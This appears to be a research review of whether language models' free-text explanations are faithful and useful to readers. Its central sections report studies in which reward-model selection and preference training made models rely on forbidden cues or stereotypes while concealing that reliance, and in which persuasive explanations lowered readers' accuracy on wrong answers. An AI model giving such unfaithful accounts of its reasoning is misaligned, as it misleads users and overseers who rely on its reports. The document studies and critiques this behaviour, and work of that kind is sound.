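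Label support did differ, but in opposite directions on the two tasks. On CommonsenseQA, workers found less support for labels that GPT-3 hadn't chosen, as you'd expect if GPT-3 used the same knowledge to answer and to explain. On SNLI, they found more support for such labels. One possible reason is the mix of labels in each group. Marasović and colleagues found that people rated GPT-3's explanations of entailment far below its explanations of "neutral", so a group with many entailment pairs would score badly whatever GPT-3 had predicted.

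Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use, and they don't condone deploying them until researchers understand the phenomenon better. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't measure faithfulness, because GPT-3 was explaining labels it had been given rather than its own answers. The experiment does show that people's approval of an explanation doesn't indicate whether the model would have chosen the label itself, so there is no reason to expect a filter trained to predict that approval to do better.

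They suggest two possible causes for the similar ratings. GPT-3 may have enough knowledge about several answer options to justify any of them. Alternatively, the usual ways of getting a prediction from a language model may work badly, so that GPT-3 gives a wrong label despite having the knowledge to choose the right one. If so, the two groups of items differ less than the split implies, and similar ratings are less surprising.

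### A forbidden cue

A better test needs a model that explains its own answers and an influence on those answers that researchers can switch off. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two such tasks in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. In each, the prompt contains a cue that points to a particular answer and an instruction not to use the cue. Siegel and colleagues had called for this kind of test.

In the maths task, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers a multiple-choice algebra question. Its prompt includes a "math book" of three problems, two of them solved, and an instruction not to use the solutions. One of the solved problems is the question itself. In the pronoun task, the model reads about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "___ service", and has to fill the blank with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about jobs.

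To measure the cue's influence, Ferreira and colleagues removed the cue by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the job with a neutral word such as "person". If the model then gives fewer correct answers or fewer stereotyped ones, the cue had been affecting its answers.

A larger language model checked each response for an admission that the cue had been used. The researchers also read 100 responses for each task, and their judgments matched the model's on 95% of the maths responses and 79% of the pronoun responses. Most of the model's mistakes on the pronoun task were marking admissions where there were none.

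The selection step resembles that of the acceptability filter. The model writes up to 16 responses, each with step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. A reward model, trained to score responses as people would, picks the one it scores highest. The table shows results using a reward model with 27 billion weights.

| Measure | One random response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
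| Maths, correct without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Maths, admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns, stereotyped with the job in the sentence | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns, stereotyped without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns, admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Selection made the pronoun answers worse. Stereotyped answers rose by about 16 points when the sentence named a job and by 2 when it didn't, so the effect of naming a job grew from 7.6 points to 20.9. Admissions rose by 7 points, less than half as much as the stereotyped answers.

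However, these overall rates can't show whether the admissions occurred in the responses that the cue influenced. The checking model also found admissions when the sentence had no job in it, in 9.8% of single responses and 8.1% of selected ones. After subtracting these, the job raised the admission rate by 13.5 points in single responses and 22.2 points in selected ones. In both cases, this was larger than the job's effect on the answers. So the pronoun figures are good evidence that selecting by reward increased stereotyping, but weaker evidence that it increased concealment.

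The maths result is also weaker evidence against choosing by approval than it first appears. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised accuracy by 18 points with the forbidden solution in the prompt and by 22 points without it, so the reward model was mostly picking better mathematics. The advantage from having the solution narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0. The admission rate fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, a difference of two or three responses out of 254. Still, the model almost never admitted using the solution, and choosing by approval did not correct this.

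Ferreira and colleagues also classified individual responses, counting an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it, and the explanation didn't mention the cue. The share of such explanations rose steadily as the reward model had more responses to choose from. But selection inflates this share, because the researchers used the reward model's chosen response for the original prompt and a random response for the changed one. Even with no cue in either prompt, the best of 16 maths responses would be right 78.6% of the time and a random one 56.4%, so the two would often differ.

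### Why a scorer favours silence

To see what the reward model rewards, Ferreira and colleagues had a language model write three responses to each of 200 maths problems. One was wrong and didn't mention the solutions. The other two were right, and only one of them admitted using the solutions. When the prompt forbade using them, the reward model scored the correct response that admitted it below the one that didn't. Without that rule in the prompt, the admission did not lower the score.

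A scorer that reads only the text can mark down a violation only if the text admits it. Marking down an admitted violation is reasonable in itself, but the scorer ends up penalizing the admission instead of the violation. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a human judge has the same limitation.

### Training on what the scorer prefers

Choosing among responses changes a model only if the model is then trained on those choices, which developers commonly do to make models follow human preferences.

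For each training question, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes it more likely to produce the higher-reward response and less likely to produce the other. The next table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, defined as before. The comparison is fair here because the model answers both versions of the prompt in the same way. "Majority" means the researchers sampled 16 responses and went by what most of them did.

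| Model | Maths, greedy | Maths, majority | Pronouns, greedy | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Trained with an 8-billion-weight reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Trained with the 27-billion-weight reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons. On the pronoun task, their share among majority answers rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell with the smaller one. So preference training can make explanations less faithful, depending on which explanations the reward model scores highly and what information it lacks.

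Unlike choosing the best of 16, training also increased the model's reliance on the forbidden maths solutions. With the larger reward model, the advantage from using them under greedy decoding grew from 18.1 points to 23.9, while the rate at which the model admitted using them rose only from 1.6% to 4.3%.

A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave broadly similar results. Picking the best of its 16 responses raised stereotyped answers from 55.8% to 68.1%, while admissions fell from 27.6% to 26.5%.

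### Showing the scorer a causal test

If the problem is that the scorer can't see what influenced the answer, an obvious remedy is to tell it. Ferreira and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Have the model answer the question with the cue in the prompt.
2. Have it answer again with the cue removed.
3. If the two answers differ, add a sentence to the first response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
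4. Score the response, including any added sentence, with the reward model.

The reward model needs no extra training because it already gives lower scores to admitted violations. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the cue favours the first answer and not the second. This produces fewer false alarms but requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

When the larger reward model chose the best of 16 responses, the stricter version removed 41% of the cue's remaining advantage on maths and 71% of its effect on pronouns. The simpler version removed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information about which answers had changed, not from the wording.

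In the training experiments, the remedy lowered the share of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. The reduction was large on pronouns. With the larger reward model and greedy decoding, the share fell from 20.8% to 12.3% with the stricter version of the remedy and to 10.7% with the simpler one, both below the untrained model's 13.7%. The effect on maths was small. Among majority answers, 31.6% to 35.2% of explanations were still unfaithful, compared with 27.2% before any training.

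When the reward model only chose among responses, the remedy hardly changed how often they stated that the cue had been used. On pronouns, the rate was 29.0% with the stricter version and 30.3% without it. The remedy seems to work mostly by favouring responses that the cue hadn't influenced. That leaves less influence to disclose, but it doesn't make the model better at describing any that remains.

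The method also requires knowing which cue to remove and how to remove it without changing anything else. That is easy when researchers have planted the cue. But if a model relies on dozens of weak cues in the wording of SNLI hypotheses, researchers first have to find them. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having language models look for sensitive features and rewrite the input without them, but they didn't test this.

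There is little evidence so far that the benefit carries over to new tasks. The models trained on the maths task were also tested on 300 programming questions in the same format. In five of eight comparisons, the forbidden solutions helped the models trained with the remedy less than those trained without it, but most of these differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Admission rates stayed about the same.

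### What carries over to a crowdworker filter

An acceptability filter shares the reward model's blind spot, but differs from it in several ways that matter.

The reward model scored both the answer and the explanation in each of the 16 responses. Choosing a response therefore also meant choosing an answer, which accounted for much of the change in the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter chose among five explanations of one fixed label, so it couldn't make the labels more accurate or more stereotyped.

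The prompts in Ferreira and colleagues' study also prohibited using the cue, so the reward model could penalize an explanation for admitting its use. The crowdworkers had no such rule to enforce, but they might still reject a truthful description of a shortcut because it was a bad justification.

A filter that only selects explanations doesn't change how the model writes them, but training a model on the filter's choices can. Yang and colleagues did this by using the filter to pick training examples. Those examples came from existing datasets, so the model learned from other writers' justifications and got no signal about its own decisions. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, the scorer ranked the model's own responses, so training could reinforce responses that used the cue without mentioning it.

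The reward-model experiments show one way that choosing explanations by approval can go wrong, but we can't tell from them how often that would happen with a crowdworker filter on CommonsenseQA or SNLI.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by McMillan and colleagues as evidence that preference training can make explanations more faithful in particular settings. But any improvement is a side effect, because the reward doesn't measure faithfulness. Cheah and colleagues changed the reward so that it did.

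One of their examples is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if "secretly" is inserted before "stayed". A faithful explanation of the model's answer to the edited question should mention "secretly" if inserting it changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

They turned this rule into a reward. An explanation gets 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or doesn't mention one that left the answer unchanged, and 0 otherwise. Human opinion plays no part in the reward. For each question, the model sees its answer and writes 16 explanations, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

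Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Some models learned from random words such as adverbs, and others from hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The score is the correlation between *I* and *M*, a version of Siegel and colleagues' test.

| Insertion | Llama 3.1 8B, after training | Qwen3 8B, after training |
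|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hints about the answer | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Scores before training were near zero, so the gains are large. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions had changed the answer. With that balance, a model would score about 0.66 if it mentioned 83% of the insertions that changed the answer and 17% of those that didn't.

Balancing also makes the scores higher than they would be on ordinary text. If 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, as in Siegel and colleagues' ComVE test, the same two mention rates would give a correlation of only about 0.20.

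The models kept much of their improvement on StrategyQA and ComVE, two datasets not used in training, with scores as high as 0.691. The improvement carried over much less to a new kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, but the effect didn't appear in Qwen or when training on hints and testing on random words. Cheah and colleagues take the 0.178 as a sign that Llama had partly learned a general rule connecting influence with disclosure, though the evidence is weak because only one of the two models showed the effect.

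They also trained models with a different method to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this but still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers. Being able to detect an influence therefore doesn't make a model report it, and the reward seems to be needed for that. However, the paper gives the same scores on hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting an influence as for disclosing it. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the comparison between the two kinds of training needs checking.

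A more basic problem is that the training labels came from the model as it was before training. Its decisions may have changed since then, so training could reward an explanation for describing what the old model would have done. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether the decisions changed or whether the models still answered as accurately.

A model may also be able to use a shortcut for hints, mentioning the teacher's opinion whenever its answer agrees with the teacher and leaving it out otherwise. That rule would often be right, and it needs only the text of the prompt and the answer. No such shortcut exists for random words, which may be why scores on them were lower.

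The researchers looked for some other shortcuts. The models didn't start copying more of the prompt, but their explanations got shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter explanations may leave out context a reader needs. They collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would find the more faithful explanations more or less acceptable.

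### Learning to name the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built faithful explanations and trained models to imitate them, instead of rewarding models for producing them. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open model based on Llama 2.

They started with the model's prediction *ŷ* for an input *x*. They blanked out each word *w* in turn and measured how far the probability of that prediction fell:

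*I*(*w*) = *P*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *P*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

The word with the largest fall became the explanation. In one SNLI item from the study, a fisherman uses a phone on his boat, and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping there. If a model's answer depends mainly on the word "sleeping", this method makes "sleeping" the correct explanation, even though a crowdworker would probably reject it as a reason.

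Doi and colleagues taught the models to express such an explanation by listing the word, rewriting the input with the word blanked out, or replacing it with another word so that the prediction would change. These explanations are easy to test, though they are not free text. An explanation counts as faithful if making the edit it implies changes the model's answer. The table shows the share of the larger model's explanations that passed before and after training.

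| Style | Sentiment of posts | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, 15 of 18 scores rose, but most were still low, partly because often no single word decides the answer. On the sentiment task, even the explanations the researchers built passed the test only 30% to 44% of the time. Training the models on correct labels instead of explanations mostly didn't help, so the gains didn't come only from practice at the task.

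Training in one explanation style often improved the others. Only training to list the word carried over reliably to new tasks, with modest gains. A model trained to list the word for sentiment improved by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on news topics.

After the larger model learned to list words, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics, according to Doi and colleagues' own figures, although they report no significant drop. This weakens the faithfulness results. If the model also became less sure of its answers, removing any one word would be more likely to change them, and its explanations would pass the test more often without being any better. This can't account for the whole improvement, because on the sentiment task accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% and the share of faithful explanations still nearly doubled.

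## Do accepted explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the model decided, because a reader who lacks a fact can use it whatever the model did with it. Readers might gain three different things, and each needs its own measurement:

- **A correct answer.** Researchers compare people's accuracy with and without the explanation.
- **A sound judgement of whether to rely on the model.** Researchers score people separately on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Someone who believes everything scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.
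- **The ability to answer similar questions alone.** Researchers would have to show people explanations, take them away and then ask new questions.

The crowdworkers who judged acceptability already had the gold label, so the explanation couldn't help them find the answer or decide whether to believe it. Newer experiments come closer to real use. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judge whether each of eight answers is right or wrong and earn 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers are wrong. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also counts how often a reader's feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer.

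### Ratings and later usefulness

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compares people's ratings of explanations with the explanations' usefulness to a second model. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. One learned only to write explanations, and the other also learned to predict labels. A classifier read a question, one answer option and the explanation, and decided whether the option was right. Three of the researchers rated explanations of 200 items per dataset. For each source of explanations, the table shows the share of "yes" ratings on ECQA and the classifier's accuracy after training on explanations from that source.

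| Source of explanations | Support the label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning | New information | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 51.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, explanations and labels | 32.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| People | 68.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% | 17.3% | 94.5% |

The raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the first model's explanations as in the second's, but the two sets helped the classifier equally. Most of the second model's new information was false. Kunz and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that it may still have contained useful hints. For example, one question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option was "painful memories". The second model's explanation was "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed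 is called a bad person", which is nonsense but includes a feeling that might fit better.

The paper's title claims more than this comparison supports. The evidence comes mainly from one pair of small models, and the human-written explanations were both the highest rated and by far the most useful. Some human-written explanations give away the label by stating that an option isn't correct, which would help a classifier more than a person. On e-SNLI, the two models' explanations were about equally useful, and the classifier did better without either.

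The classifier benefited from GPT-2's explanations only after training on them alongside the right answers, an advantage that readers rarely get. This training presumably taught it when to ignore the explanations. When Kunz and colleagues trained it on human-written explanations instead and then gave it GPT-2's, its ECQA accuracy fell to 25.3% and 23.1%, below its score with no explanations.

Automatic scores, which usually measure overlap with a human-written explanation, are an even less direct measure of usefulness than human ratings. Schuff and colleagues compared such scores with crowdworkers' ratings of fifteen question-answering systems, and most correlations were below 0.5. Those systems gave selected sentences as explanations. For free-text explanations, Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kayser and colleagues, in which the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of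 only 0.29 with human ratings.

Schuff and colleagues also found that the main score on a public leaderboard tracked human ratings less closely among later systems, and some correlations turned negative. Developers may have learned to raise the score without improving the explanations, but ten real systems are too few to establish a trend. Helpfulness ratings can also mislead. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people trusted one decision aid more and rated it more helpful, but performed better with another.

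### Do readers get more answers right?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations help people answer questions. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They avoided CommonsenseQA and NLI, where people already did better than models. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers counted an explanation as useful only if the majority answer was wrong before the crowdworkers read it and right afterwards. The table shows the StrategyQA results.

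| Model | Model's own accuracy | Readers wrong, then right | Readers right both times | Readers wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% |

Readers answered 74% of questions correctly after reading GPT-3's explanations, 65% after reading T5-3B's and 56% after reading T5-Large's, even though T5-Large was the most accurate model. These figures are the sums of the middle two columns of reader results. On OpenBookQA, 15% of all explanations were useful, and readers answered incorrectly after reading 55% of all explanations.

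Explanations corrected at least a third of readers' initial errors on StrategyQA. Across the three models, readers went from wrong to right on 17.8% of questions and were wrong after reading the explanation on 35.0%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that only about a fifth of explanations are useful, but that figure understates how well the explanations corrected errors, because it counts questions that readers had already answered correctly. The net benefit is unknown because the 35.0% combines readers who stayed wrong with readers who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

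A false explanation can also lead readers to the right answer. In one example, readers had to decide whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation put the start of that movement in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. Readers changed their answer from "no" to "yes", which is correct, so the explanation counted as useful.

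The researchers had people judge explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factuality, new information and conciseness, to find out what useful explanations have in common. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness. When an explanation had all six properties other than coherence (freedom from irrelevant material) and association with the model's label, its odds of being useful were only about 15% higher (an increase of 0.139 in log odds).

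An explanation's association with the label is close to its support for the label. This association didn't matter here because the model was often wrong, and an explanation that supports a wrong answer well does harm.

### Similar questions

Joshi and colleagues then tried judging an explanation's usefulness by whether it also helps readers answer related questions. They used GPT-3 to write three kinds of related question, which people checked. Some rephrased the original question, some changed it so that the answer flipped, and some required similar reasoning. For example, "Can oranges be bad for health?" requires similar reasoning to "Can fruits rich in vitamin C be bad for health?" Readers answered the related question before and after seeing the explanation for the original one.

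Explanations that had been useful for the original question generally raised accuracy on the new ones, and explanations that hadn't been useful often lowered it. This is partly due to the test's design, since a fact that answers a question will usually answer a rephrased version of it. Questions that require similar reasoning are a harder test. Useful explanations helped more on these questions than explanations of questions that readers had already got right.

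The researchers turned this into an automatic score by replacing the readers with two small language models, only one of which saw the explanation. Each related question scores 1 if only the model with the explanation is right, 0 if both are right, and −1 if the model with the explanation is wrong. The explanation's overall score is the most common of these values. This score's association with usefulness to people was 0.23, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect prediction. The explaining model's accuracy and similarity to a human-written explanation each reached only 0.04, so the score was the best predictor of the three but still a poor one. Training T5-Large to raise the score increased the share of useful explanations from 15.1% to 17.0% and lowered the model's accuracy by two points.

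None of this tests whether readers can answer without the explanation, because they could still see it when they answered the new question. The closest evidence comes from *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, which found that model-written explanations gave people learning a strategy no advantage over working by themselves.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims from a dataset written to fool people were true. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of claims. The table shows workers' accuracy separately for claims GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong, including for workers who never saw its verdict.

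| What readers saw with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, readers were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. They spent one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything unusual.

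The study didn't include readers who saw the verdict without an explanation, so some of the effect may come from the verdict alone. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the explanation's effect from the verdict's. In August 2024, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's explanations after the researchers asked it to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The last column below is the average of the other two.

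| What readers saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made readers more likely to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. They raised readers' accuracy by 11 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The drop alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically clear. Readers' accuracy was very low when the assistant was wrong, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

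Readers also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. A filter trained to predict those ratings would have been almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some readers also took the explanations as reports of the model's reasoning. In a smaller study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues found that nine thought its responses described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

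Longer explanations add to the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. With ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

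The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none, but the long explanations made them no better at spotting errors (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for no explanation).

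Newer models can be just as persuasive when they are wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. The study tested persuasive conversations rather than explanations of a label, and later corrections reversed the effect on belief. Still, the ratings suggest that readers' impressions are not a reliable sign of truth.

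### How often the model has to be right

Whether explanations help overall depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the model is right on a share *p* of questions, readers' overall accuracy is

*p* · *A*right + (1 − *p*) · *A*wrong,

where *A*right and *A*wrong are readers' accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong. The next table applies this to the figures from Si and colleagues, keeping the explanations and readers the same and changing only *p*.

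| GPT-3.5 is right on | No help | Passages | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of claims | 59.8% | 76.5% | 81.8% |
| 78% of claims | 58.4% | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| 50% of claims | 55.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
| 30% of claims | 52.6% | 61.5% | 50.6% |

Readers score 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when the model is right, but 19 points lower when it is wrong, so explanations help more than passages only if the model is right more than 19/(8 + 19) ≈ 70% of the time. Compared with no help, explanations raise scores by 26 points when the model is right and lower them by 14 when it is wrong, so the break-even point is 35%. The same explanations can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which questions a study uses and what it compares the explanations with.

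Someone who adopted every verdict would be right as often as the model. If the model were right more than about 73% of the time, this would work better than reading the explanation and deciding for oneself. In the experiment, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time and its readers were right 74% of the time, so the readers' own judgement made the results slightly worse.

The calculation assumes that readers behave the same way however often the model is wrong. Readers who regularly found out the right answers would probably become more suspicious of a bad model and trust a good one more. Current models are right much more often than GPT-3.5 was, which improves the average effect of explanations. But that effect depends on the model's accuracy on the questions people bring to it, which may be harder than average. High average accuracy also doesn't protect readers whom a single wrong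 answer could seriously harm.

### Helping readers catch errors

Showing readers explanations for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. GPT-3.5 is right often enough that this would reduce readers' accuracy overall. The explanation for the wrong side could be convincing. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, one explanation correctly put him fifth and the other repeated the false ranking as fact.

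When the model's verdict was wrong, adding passages to the explanation raised readers' accuracy only from 35% to 43%. This difference could be due to chance, although the paper's introduction calls it significant. With passages alone, accuracy was 54%. Evidence doesn't help readers much if they have already seen a confident answer.

Sources worked better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They raised readers' accuracy whether the assistant's answer was right or wrong, and readers who saw sources without an explanation had the highest average accuracy of the four conditions. Readers opened a source about a quarter of the time. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who check sources may be more careful anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones might make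 a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Contradictions can also help readers spot an error. One of the assistant's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Readers were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 16.7% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so those three questions may have been easier. But Si and colleagues found that self-contradiction was the most common reason, at 41%, for readers to correctly reject a wrong explanation.

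Making explanations more coherent could make errors harder to catch, unless it also makes the answers more accurate. An acceptability filter that removes contradictory explanations but leaves the label unchanged would take away one of the few signs of error that readers use.

Showing all of a model's reasoning gives readers more chances to find a contradiction, but also much more to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors found the reasoning overly long and repetitive, and some turned to web searches instead. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of DeepSeek R1's reasoning as easier to understand than the original. A summary rated as clear could still leave out the step that went wrong.

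A model could also state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues tested versions of each explanation that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own probability, they kept only the ratings where it did. In those ratings, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell you which of the other options is right.
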